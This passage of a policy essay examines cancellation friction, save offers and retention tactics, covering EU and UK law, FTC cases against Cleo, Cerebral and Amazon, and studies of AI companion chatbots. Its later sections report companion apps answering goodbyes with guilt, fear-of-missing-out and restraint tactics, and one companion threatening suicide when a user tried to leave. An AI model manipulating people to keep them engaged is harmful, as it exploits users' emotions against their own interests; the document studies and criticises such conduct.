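| Economic vulnerability | Present in one customer in five | Present in 64% of those who see the screens | Present in many |
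| Exploitation of it | Doubtful, since the firm treats everyone alike | Likely, if the balance predicts who gives up | Likely |
| Material distortion | Arguable: 35% of distressed customers stay instead of 10% | Arguable, for the same reason | Likely, if the agent hides the cost or wears people down |
| Significant harm | Unlikely, at an average of £12 each | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possible, if fees and missed bills build up |

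The app's most profitable design would probably escape the ban because the loss per person is small. The 50 extra distressed customers lose £12 each, or £600 in total, but the clause refers to significant harm to a person, and it is unclear how far small losses to many people can be combined to meet that test. A customer with £11 in the bank might argue that losing £12 is significant to her. Her vulnerability is a factor under the guidelines, which gives her argument some support, but a regulator with a limited budget would probably start with predatory loans.

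The clause is therefore better seen as a ban on the worst cases than as a standard for ordinary retention. A firm would be wrong to assume that a screen is fair just because Article 5(1)(b) allows it.

### The signal that protects can also target

A firm that wants to treat distressed customers more gently has to identify them. It might look for overdraft fees, bounced payments or wages that have stopped arriving. A retention team could use the same signals to find people who can't face a long cancellation process. A model built to protect distressed customers and one built to exploit them could rank customers in almost the same order, but the firm would use the rankings differently.

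The money app's low-balance flag picks out 140 of the 200 distressed customers who try to cancel, along with 80 others. If the firm gives everyone it flags the plain exit instead of the three screens, 35 fewer distressed customers stay, and those 35 save a total of £420 after allowing for the value of the service. The firm gives up £630 in fees from them and £72 from four others. If it instead uses the flag to decide who sees the three screens, it keeps the £702 and the customers bear the loss.

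The flag also misses 60 distressed customers. The three screens keep 15 of them who would otherwise have left, which costs them £180 in total. The firm could look for the missed customers by collecting more data, but that would give it a more detailed picture of who is struggling. It could instead give everyone the plain exit, which would protect all 200 without requiring the firm to know anything about their finances.

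A firm needs to identify distress only when offering help that it can't sensibly give everyone, such as waiving a fee, lowering repayments or suggesting debt advice. It can be honest and provide a working cancel button without identifying distress, so the detection problem is smaller than it first appears. Even when a firm does need to know, customers can sometimes identify themselves. A line on the cancellation screen saying "Short of money this month? You can pause for free" doesn't require a prediction, although people who are ashamed of their debts may not click on it.

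A firm may also prefer not to know whether a customer is in financial distress. If knowing increases its legal duties, checking creates liability. Gambling companies already face this problem in the English courts.

### RTM and the gambling company

RTM is the courts' pseudonym for a former problem gambler. Between 2017 and 2019 he used Sky Betting and Gaming, which recorded his activity, profiled him and sent him targeted marketing. He sued, arguing that this was unlawful and had led him to gamble and lose more. Evidence at the trial showed that the company held around 500 continually updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. It used them to build models that predicted what customers would do next, including who would start betting during matches.

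The dispute was largely about consent. Data protection law lets a firm process personal data for marketing if the customer has given consent that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In 2018 the company made its customers scroll through new terms and a privacy notice and tick boxes to accept them. Its records showed RTM had ticked them all. He said he hadn't read the privacy notice and would have ticked the boxes only to make it go away.

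In January 2025 the High Court found for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that the 2018 process gave the company a fairly robust basis for thinking that customers in general had consented, but held that a court also had to look at the individual. She found that RTM's gambling problem had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not consented freely enough. On this reasoning, a company could design a good consent process and still lack valid consent from a customer whose addiction it could not have discovered.

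The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A firm must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the request was clear and left a real choice. It doesn't have to prove the customer's state of mind. Warby reasoned that the law defines consent as an outward indication, and that Parliament and the EU were unlikely to have intended a duty that no firm could be sure of meeting. The same problem would arise for alcohol sellers, or for a firm whose customer had been secretly threatened with a gun.

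The company itself, supported by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise: a customer's vulnerability could affect consent if the firm knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because it would require courts to investigate both the customer's state of mind and the firm's. He also read the law's concern with a "clear imbalance" of power as referring to the general relationship between a firm and its customers, not to one customer's circumstances.

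He left open other ways to challenge the use of a customer's data. Ticking a box might not be unambiguous consent if the customer had told the firm about a condition that cast real doubt on his ability to choose. Even with consent, processing his data might be unfair if the firm knew or should have known that something had overborne his will. The company's lawyer had also accepted at trial that a gambling firm can't rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis other than consent, to market to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler.

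RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly remain undecided. In September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on part of his case, and the issues it lists in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) include whether consent has a subjective element.

Warby's approach to consent seems right, because a firm needs to know when it may use someone's data. But it makes consent a weak safeguard for people in distress. Suppose the money app's customer ticks a clear, separate box allowing personalised offers because she is in a hurry to reach the cash advance. Her panic doesn't invalidate her consent. Any complaint she has would be that the firm used her data unfairly, which may depend on what the firm knew.

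Claims that depend on a firm's knowledge are hard to win. A gambler called Gibson failed to recover his losses from Betfair because the company neither knew nor ought to have known that he had a gambling problem, as the law firm CMS explains. Later, in November 2026, the High Court dismissed negligence claims against Betfair by the widow of Luke Ashton, a customer who had killed himself. A lawyer interviewed in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) said the ruling matters mainly because it narrows the circumstances in which a court will find that an operator knew of a customer's disorder. Her firm, Wiggin, represented Sky Betting in the RTM appeal, but her reading is consistent with the result in Gibson's case.

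These rulings could reward firms for not checking whether customers are in financial distress, although "ought to have known" limits how far ignorance can protect them. That limit should matter more for a money app than for a bookmaker, who can see what a customer deposits and bets but may not know whether he can afford it. The money app can see the woman's wages, rent and overdraft fees. It had also texted her that morning to warn that her balance was about to run out, so it would struggle to persuade a judge that it had no reason to know she was short of money.

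## Friction and save offers at cancellation

The money app's customer may struggle to prove what the firm knew about her finances. It is easier to show that the firm obstructed her cancellation, because anyone can count the steps between her first request to cancel and her last payment. Obstruction also wrongs every customer who tries to cancel, rich or poor, though it does more harm to one with £11 left.

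### When friction becomes obstruction

The usual test compares how hard it is to cancel with how hard it was to sign up. A firm that signs people up in two taps has shown it can build a quick process, so it needs a good reason to make cancelling take twenty minutes. Regulators don't have to decide how many screens are too many, because they can use the firm's own sign-up process as the standard.

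The standard that cancelling should be as easy as signing up is sometimes wrong. Applying for life insurance may take forty minutes of health questions, but nobody should need forty minutes to cancel it. Conversely, someone who bought a policy in a single tap may never be able to replace it at the same price, so a single tap may be too quick a way to cancel it.

*Positive friction* is a deliberate delay or extra step that helps people decide well. An insurer could answer a cancellation with "Your cover ends tonight. If your new policy starts later, choose a later date here." The message takes five seconds to read and could prevent a weekend without insurance. An identity check is also reasonable if it stops a former partner from cancelling someone's cover.

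Steps like these guard against a particular mistake, and a customer who isn't making it can complete them immediately. If fees continue during the cancellation process, the firm profits from every extra day. Stopping charges on the day the customer first asks to leave removes that profit, and the firm will then probably drop any step that has no other purpose.

The money app's three screens do badly by these standards. The list of features might remind the woman of warnings she uses, but the firm could show it beside the cancel button. The question about her reasons serves the firm's research and could come after she has cancelled. The appeal about avoiding hundreds of pounds in charges doesn't protect the man who never opens the app.

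### How much friction changes what people do

The best-known measurements of friction's effect come from Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, which offered people an identity-protection service. On the neutral screen, people could accept or decline directly. The mild version recommended accepting, replaced the plain refusal with "Other options", and asked people who still refused to explain why. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people could not leave until a countdown finished, and ended with a confusingly worded question. Acceptance was about 11% with the neutral screen, 26% with the mild version and 42% with the aggressive version.

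These figures can also be used to estimate the share of would-be refusers who gave in. On the neutral screen, 88.7% refused. If the dark patterns put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted, the mild version changed the decision of about 16% of those refusers and the aggressive version about 35%. In the money-app example, the three screens stop 28% of the distressed customers who would have left after the plain exit, and about 6% of the other customers who would have left. The 28% figure is invented, but it lies within the range that Luguri and Strahilevitz measured in the general population.

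The second experiment in "Shining a Light on Dark Patterns" tested manipulative techniques separately. Obstruction, hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective, while urging people to act now had no detectable effect. Raising the price of the service made little difference to how many people accepted it. Aggressive techniques annoyed people and mild ones didn't, so a firm that monitors complaints would tend to settle on mild friction that still works. But the participants were deciding whether to accept a new service, and someone who has already decided to stop a payment may be more determined.

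The FCA's evidence concerns a different kind of friction, the effort needed to find a loan's details. *Digital design for financial products and services* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment from January 2022 with 6,045 people who had used high-cost credit or expected to. Each applied for an imaginary loan on a mock website. Some saw the loan's details on the home page, while others had to open a menu or click a link to find them. Other versions simplified the details or held them back until the final quote.

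Most people did not see the information when it was one click away. Only 5% opened the menu containing it, and 15% clicked the link to it. In the control group, 26% correctly answered a question about repayments, roughly the share expected from guessing among the four answers. The share was about 13 percentage points lower with the menu and 11 points lower with the link. Simplifying the details and repeating them just before the decision raised the share to about 40%.

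Hiding the details did not change the share of people who accepted the loan, which was 54% in the control group. The choice was hypothetical, so real borrowers might have behaved differently. Belton and colleagues also found that the effects differed little between people in different financial situations. That fits the wider evidence that bad design works on most kinds of people.

None of this measures how many people give up on cancelling. A customer looking for a cancel link has a stronger reason to open a menu than someone browsing a loan website. The closest evidence on cancellation comes from companies' internal records, made public through US government lawsuits against them.

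### Cleo AI: no exit with an advance unpaid

Cleo AI runs an American money app that offers cash advances to people who subscribe for $5.99 or $14.99 a month. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that until at least late 2023 customers with an unpaid advance could not cancel in the app. Staff often told those who got in touch that the "system" wouldn't allow it. One customer reported that Cleo charged another month's fee after they had asked "over and over and over" to cancel.

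Customers would still have owed their advances after cancelling, so a lender's reasonable wish to be repaid is a weak reason to keep them subscribed. According to the FTC, most people on the cheaper plan received advances of less than $45. Someone who needed two more months to repay $45 would have paid another $11.98 in subscription fees, more than a quarter of what she had borrowed. Under the alleged policy, customers who took longest to repay paid the most in extra fees, so it fell hardest on those in distress even without a model to identify them.

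Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle the case, which also included claims that it had misled customers about the size and speed of its advances. No court ruled on the allegations. They are also not evidence about AI-driven retention, because the complaint describes an AI classifier that decided whether to offer a customer an advance and how much, but does not allege that AI chose which customers to try to keep, or how.

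### Cerebral: the button that lasted two weeks

Cerebral sells online mental-health treatment by monthly subscription. The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2024), which followed a referral from the FTC, describes in unusual detail how the company allegedly chose its cancellation process. For about two weeks in April 2020, clients could cancel by clicking a button in their online profile. The chief executive, Kyle Robertson, allegedly worried that this made it "really easy to keep hitting 'Continue with cancellation'". He told staff that churn had become much worse, and Cerebral removed the button.

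Clients then had to email, and staff contacted many of them to ask questions and try to change their minds. Cerebral kept billing clients until staff confirmed the cancellation. From October 2020, it sent departing clients a questionnaire in which their answers could lead to further questions, and some versions included a discount offer. The government alleges that Cerebral charged clients more than 56,000 times after they had both asked to cancel and completed this questionnaire. It also alleges that, from October 2019 to May 2022, Cerebral took a total of over $8 million from clients after they had asked to cancel.

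Cerebral restored the button in May 2022, after Robertson had left. An internal message that month forecast a "5-20% Expected increase in cancellation requests and voluntary churn". If Cerebral's monthly churn had been 10% and had risen by a fifth, to 12%, the average subscription would have shortened from ten payments to just over eight. The 5–20% was only a forecast, and the spring of 2020 was not a controlled experiment, because Cerebral was very young and the pandemic had just begun. But the message shows roughly how much people inside the company thought the difficult exit was reducing cancellations.

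Robertson had allegedly told staff at Cerebral to find the cancellation process "best for minimizing churn". A retention team gives a bandit algorithm the same goal, but the algorithm can't read complaints as Cerebral's staff could. One Cerebral client wrote that the process seemed designed to stop a person with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from finishing it.

Some of Cerebral's questions had a plausible clinical purpose. It asked departing clients whether they would continue treatment elsewhere, which someone about to stop medication may need to discuss, but a clinician can discuss it with them after billing has stopped. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle allegations about its cancellation practices and its handling of patients' data. Robertson did not join that settlement.

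### Amazon's "Iliad"

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its subscription for delivery and streaming. The agency alleged that Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Customers allegedly had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel, although they could join with one or two clicks. Amazon had simplified the process shortly before the lawsuit.

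In September 2025 Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers (TechSpot, *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect*, 2026). Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and let members cancel by the method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay. An independent supervisor monitors how Amazon distributes the refunds.

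Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. Shortly before, a judge had ruled that it broke the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, but that ruling concerned sign-up, not cancellation. No court decided whether a four-page cancellation process is too hard, so other companies can still dispute the point.

### Three legal tests

All three companies used a *negative option*, a sale in which the customer's silence counts as consent to further charges. US federal law allows this, but the FTC has three main ways to challenge how a firm handles cancellation.

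The government can allege deception, which means misrepresenting or misleadingly omitting a fact likely to affect the customer's choice. Cerebral advertised that clients could "Cancel anytime", and the government alleged that they couldn't. A company that describes its cancellation process truthfully can pass this test even if the process is exhausting.

The FTC can allege that a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If the money app operated in the US, its 50 extra distressed customers would together lose the equivalent of £600. That loss could count as substantial under the FTC's longstanding policy that a small harm to many people can qualify. The test therefore suits this case better than the European ban on exploitative AI, which may require significant harm to one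 person. The benefits are also small, since the other customers gain only £80. It would be harder to show that customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The firm would say that anyone could have tapped through three screens, while the FTC could point to the number who tried and gave up.

The third way is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which applies to negative options sold online. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and provide a simple mechanism to stop recurring charges. The last requirement is the most useful here because the FTC doesn't need to prove that anyone was misled. The Act does not define "simple", but in a 2021 policy statement the FTC took it to mean that cancelling should be at least as easy as signing up.

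### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC tried to turn that reading into a detailed rule. Its existing negative-option rule dates from 1973 and covers only clubs that announce each shipment and send it unless the customer refuses. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that the rule applied to just 25 sellers.

The FTC's 2023 proposal would have required sellers to get a customer's clear consent before presenting a "save". According to the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), a save meant any further offer, change to the agreement or reason to stay that a seller presented to someone trying to cancel. A seller could have asked on screen, "Would you like to hear about other offers?", and a customer who said no would have gone straight to cancellation.

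The FTC dropped this limit from the final rule, along with a requirement for annual reminders, and said it would seek further comment on both. The final rule still required cancelling to be at least as easy as joining, in every medium. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, six days before the main compliance date. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining negative option billing* that the ruling rested entirely on procedure, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis the law requires when a rule's economic effect exceeds $100 million.

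In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with a request for comments, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). Complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The FTC asks whether it is unfair or deceptive to offer a discount instead of promptly honouring a request to cancel. It also asks how many people accept save offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse. It has a further question about outside companies that manage subscriptions, which could include vendors paid for each cancellation they prevent. TechSpot reported that the FTC had not announced a replacement rule by early October 2026.

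The FTC can still sue under ROSCA in the meantime. On 2 October 2026, the agency and two states sued a contact-lens retailer, partly for failing to disclose adequately how customers could cancel automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts about 30 states with their own versions of the federal rule. California allows save offers as long as the option to cancel stays prominent and immediately accessible, according to Mondaq's *First municipal click to cancel rules on the horizon*.

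The *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), in force since 1 October 2026, is the first such rule from an American city. It requires a cancellation process that is as easy to use as sign-up and in the same medium. A save offer is unlawful if it obstructs or unreasonably delays cancellation, or puts unreasonable conditions on it. Cobalt Law reads the city's wording as less permissive than the state law it resembles, though perhaps with the same result. The DCWP says it intends the two to be fully consistent.

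A firm that breaks New York City's rule must repay what it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel, which removes much of the profit from delay, at least when the city catches the firm. Civil penalties start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. But the rule exempts banks, other licensed financial institutions and anything regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers, so it doesn't protect a customer who is cancelling home insurance.

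### Cancelling in Britain and the European Union

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 will require firms that sell subscriptions to send reminders before certain renewals and allow a cooling-off period after free trials and some longer renewals. Customers will have to be able to end the contract in a straightforward way, without steps that aren't reasonably necessary, and online if they joined online. The government first planned to start these rules in spring 2026, then delayed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

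A save offer is never necessary to end a contract, so a compulsory one looks hard to defend under that wording. An offer shown beside a working cancel button adds no step. The regime excludes financial services such as banking, credit and insurance, where the FCA's general duties apply instead. If a budgeting app also lends money, the regime could cover its budgeting service while the FCA's duties cover its lending.

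The EU's requirement, by contrast, covers financial services. Since 19 June 2026, a 2023 directive has required firms to provide a *withdrawal function* when consumers have a right to withdraw from a contract they made through a website or app. The customer presses a control labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, identifies herself and the contract, and confirms. The firm must then acknowledge her withdrawal without undue delay.

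The withdrawal function is a limited remedy for unwanted subscriptions because it covers only the withdrawal period, usually the first 14 days, when a customer can undo a new contract without giving a reason. A customer who stopped using a money app months ago is too late to use it. The directive also lists three manipulative practices in financial services, including making a service harder to end than to start, but each member state has to act against only one of the three.

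The Digital Fairness Act could close that gap. The Commission consulted in 2025 on subscriptions, dark patterns and unfair personalisation for the act, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act cannot help customers trying to cancel now.

| Regime | Credit and insurance | Save offers |
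|---|---|---|
| US federal law (ROSCA) | Reaches non-bank lenders such as Cleo; the FTC has no authority over banks and little over insurance | No explicit rule |
| New York City | Mostly exempt | Allowed unless they obstruct, unreasonably delay or impose unreasonable conditions |
| UK subscription regime | Excluded | No explicit ban, but no unnecessary steps |
| EU withdrawal function | Included, for a short period after purchase | No explicit ban, but the directive sets out the steps |
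| Digital Fairness Act | Undecided | Undecided |

The American and British rules on cancellation are therefore weakest in two of the markets where an unwanted payment is most likely to hurt someone. This is partly justified because financial regulators have their own powers, and ending a loan or an insurance policy is more complicated than ending a streaming subscription. But that complexity does not seem to justify hiding the cancel button.

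### The dispute over save offers

Firms can fairly argue that save offers help some customers. A customer who cancels because she can't afford £6 a month may be glad to pay £3. If the app saves her a £12 charge in some months, she is £9 better off in those months at the lower price, compared with £6 at full price. A free pause might suit her better still. Under a complete ban on save offers, she would lose the app or keep paying full price without learning that she had another choice.

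The same discount can be bad for someone else. Suppose the firm offers the man half price for three months, after which the fee returns to £6. He accepts, feels he has dealt with the problem, and forgets about it again. Over a year he pays £9 at the reduced rate and £54 at the full rate, so although the firm can truthfully report that he saved £9, he has spent £63 on something he doesn't use.

Save offers also affect people who never see one. If a firm lowers its price only for customers who are about to leave, it can respond to a cheaper rival without cutting the price for everyone else. The FTC is asking when save offers produce lower prices and when they stop people from moving to a competitor. One offer could do both, since the customer who accepts it pays less and the rival loses its chance to win her.

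Much of the dispute is about timing. If people stay because they want the discount, most of them should still want it thirty seconds after cancelling. A firm could confirm the cancellation first, then show an offer that customers can accept with one tap to restore the account. Suppose 190 of 1,000 customers stay when the offer comes first, and 120 come back when it follows the confirmation. The other 70 probably include some who didn't read the later message, but also some who had stayed only because the process wore them out. A firm that refuses even to try the second order gives the impression that it relies on wearing customers out.

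Insurance and debt plans are harder cases, because leaving can do harm that a later offer won't repair. Before a borrower gives up her plan, the system should tell her that she can ask for lower payments. This justifies giving her that one piece of information when she is deciding, but not making a second appeal after she has read it.

This evidence supports limiting save offers more strongly than banning them. The consent requirement that the FTC dropped in 2024 was a modest limit that would have required one extra click from interested customers and let everyone else leave. The most important missing evidence is the data the FTC is now requesting, especially on whether people who accept these offers are better off six months later.

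### When the exit is a conversation

A conversational agent can keep asking questions indefinitely, whereas a web page has a limited number of screens. Cerebral's staff and its adaptive questionnaire could also keep adding questions, but more slowly. The FTC's 2023 definition of a save included reasons to keep the existing offer, which would cover nearly everything a retention agent says after a customer asks to leave.

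An agent could also make cancelling easier than any existing method does. A customer who was already logged in could type "cancel my subscription" and receive confirmation a second later that she wouldn't be charged again, without having to find a menu or remember a password. For someone who dreads dealing with money, that would be much better than waiting in a phone queue.

It can be hard to tell whether a customer has asked to cancel. "Cancel it" is clear, but a customer who says "I don't think I can afford this any more" could be asking to leave or asking for help. If the agent cancelled at once, she might miss a free pause she would have liked. The agent can settle this by asking, "Do you want to cancel now, or hear about pausing for free?" If she says cancel, any further persuasion is a save attempt against her stated wish.

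California's rule for phone cancellations is a workable model for chat agents. Before making a save offer, the business must tell the customer that she can complete the cancellation at any time by saying that she wants to "cancel", or words to that effect. A chat agent could display the same notice, and software outside the language model could carry out the instruction so that the agent couldn't override it. A notice that only disclosed the agent's purpose would be a poor substitute, since "Sponsored" labels did little to make the sales chatbot less effective in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

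A firm should also keep a working cancel button. Someone who joined by tapping a screen but can leave only by arguing with a chatbot finds it harder to leave than to join, even if the chatbot is polite. New York City's rule would require firms to let customers cancel through the same medium they used to sign up, and just as easily. An agent that keeps asking questions after a customer has clearly asked to cancel would also risk unreasonably delaying the cancellation, even if it were friendly and truthful throughout.

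## Emotional appeals in mental-health and companion services

A money app's retention agent mostly has to argue about fees and features, but a companion chatbot, which offers friendship, romance or emotional support, can answer a goodbye by implying that the user is abandoning someone. Mental-health support raises a further difficulty because a service sometimes has a good reason to ask a departing user another question.

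### Recovery also counts as churn

A retention system counts a user who leaves a therapy app as a loss, even if the user has recovered. Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean the app is helping. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing* notes that some studies found infrequent use of a digital service as effective as frequent use, and that people may spend longer on an app because it is hard to use.

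A better target is *effective engagement*, which *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health* defines as enough engagement to achieve the intended outcomes. That amount varies with the programme and the person, so a provider has to measure how much is enough. One person may learn a lasting skill in a single in-depth session, while another may need brief, well-timed prompts for a long time.

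The difference matters most to someone who is short of money. Suppose a therapy app costs £40 a month and a typical user improves for two months, then stays level. A user who subscribes for a year pays £400 after she has stopped improving. Continued use might prevent a relapse, so that money isn't necessarily wasted. The provider could test this by offering a random half of its recovered users the chance to stop early and return for free, then comparing how the two halves are doing a year later.

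### Do people who use an app more get better?

People who use mental-health apps more improve slightly more, on average. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, reviewed 28 studies drawn from randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. In the 13 with enough data to combine, the correlation between use and improvement was 0.16, which would mean that differences in use account for under 3% of the variation in improvement. Seven other studies reported no significant association but gave no figures. When the researchers counted those as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11.

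The 28 studies tested 73 associations between a measure of use and a symptom, and only 16 were statistically significant in the expected direction. Time spent on the app and days of use each had only one significant result out of seven. The studies used more than 40 measures of engagement, so a company that wanted to make its product look good would have many to choose from. Only two trials involved chatbots.

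The correlation also does not prove that using an app more makes people better. *Aurora*, a study of 38 people using a therapy app in Mexico, found that anxiety and depression scores each fell by about 0.4 points more for every extra module completed. The modules may have helped, but people whose depression is lifting also find it easier to start another one. Conversely, people who recover quickly and leave early would make use look less helpful than it is. A trial that randomly encouraged some users to complete more modules would be better evidence.

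Even if the modules caused all of the improvement in the Mexican study, they took little time, since the median participant spent a total of 98 minutes on the app's activities. This gives some support for reminding a user about an unfinished module, but almost none for prolonging a conversation she is trying to end.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. In records from three services, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. A goodbye signals to the software that the user is about to leave, much as tapping the cancel button does.

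The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and, as a contrast, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified the 1,200 replies by hand.

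None of Flourish's replies contained a manipulative tactic. Across the other apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained at least one, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the tactics into six types:

- **Premature exit** suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Fear of missing out** hints at something she will miss, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing."
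- **Emotional neglect** implies that her departure will hurt the chatbot.
- **Pressure to respond** demands an answer to a question.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** carries on as if she hadn't sent it.
- **Restraint** describes her as unable to leave, for instance because the chatbot's character has grabbed her arm.

The researchers tested these replies in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

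| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds spent after it | Average messages sent after it | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
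| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's figure of a rise in engagement of up to 14 times comes from the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, which averaged 3.6, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply also kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

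### Curiosity, anger and good manners

People rated their feelings after the chat, and statistical analysis linked their extra engagement to curiosity and anger, with no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". People who felt angrier tended to send more messages and write more words, but not to stay longer, which would fit a quick protest. The researchers had not expected guilt to matter much after a single short conversation, and it might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

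Many people who wrote again after a manipulative reply were being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which this happened. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered courteously. One reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A dashboard would count all these messages as engagement, even though many came from people who were trying to leave.

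In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so an app doesn't need to build a long relationship before using it.

The last column of the table should worry regulators more than the headline figure. The three replies that implied neglect, demanded an answer or described restraint significantly raised people's intention to quit, so a company that tracked churn would have a reason to drop them. The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. As with mild dark patterns, a firm that relied on customers' anger as a warning would probably keep using that reply.

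### What the audit and experiments leave open

The audit measured how apps reply when a simulated user says goodbye after four exchanges. Real users talk for longer and about other things, so the share of their goodbyes that apps answer with manipulation could be higher or lower than 37%. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly picked popular characters. A character written to be possessive may grab the user's arm because the role calls for it, and some users will have chosen the character for that trait. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned.

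Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, although its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result is weaker evidence about why Flourish behaved this way, because it also differed from the other apps in its business model, and a single app isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The experiments are good evidence that the replies cause people to stay, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. But the participants were paid volunteers who weren't selected for loneliness, illness or money trouble. They talked to the chatbot as part of a study and had no subscription to cancel. Someone who depends on a companion might find its emotional appeals much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore them. The researchers also didn't observe whether people who stayed longer went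 on to pay for another month.

### Sixteen people and their companions

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is a much smaller study of people who are attached to a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also took part in a diary exercise, in which they could share screenshots of their conversations.

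One woman had decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another woman tried to break up with a companion that had become controlling, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person but was still frightened, and she is now wary of trying another AI relationship.

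A third participant said that when she argued with her companion, it would block her and she would have to win it back. The quarrels used up her daily allowance of free messages, after which she had to pay for more. The company earned more when they happened, whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose.

Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. Their first recommendation is to let users leave, and they suggest that a companion could accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

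Interviews like these can reveal behaviour that a four-message audit would never reach, such as a suicide threat in the middle of a break-up, and what it was like to receive one, but not how common such behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The researchers had no access to the companies, so their description of companions as "designed" to hold on to people is an inference from users' accounts. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on a mentally ill character in a book.

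Some participants valued their companions. One, who is autistic, felt that his companion understood his trouble with his family, and he considered the $40 he paid well spent. He had also wanted to leave the platform but couldn't stick to the decision.

### When someone in crisis says goodbye

Suppose a user of a support app types, "I can't do this any more. Goodbye." A reply that asks, "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" and gives the number of a crisis line is far better than a cheerful "Take care!" Someone applying the six categories mechanically might still record it as pressure to respond, because it asks a question of a person who has just said goodbye.

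The safety check differs from the hook because it responds to a sign of danger rather than to the goodbye itself. If the app asked the same question after "Goodnight, I'm up early tomorrow," it would be using concern as a pretext to keep her talking. The check also directs the user to people who can help her whether or not she keeps her subscription, while a hook leads back into the chat. Finally, the check doesn't require any claim about the chatbot's feelings. "Please don't go, I'm frightened for you" makes the user responsible for comforting the software when she is least able to.

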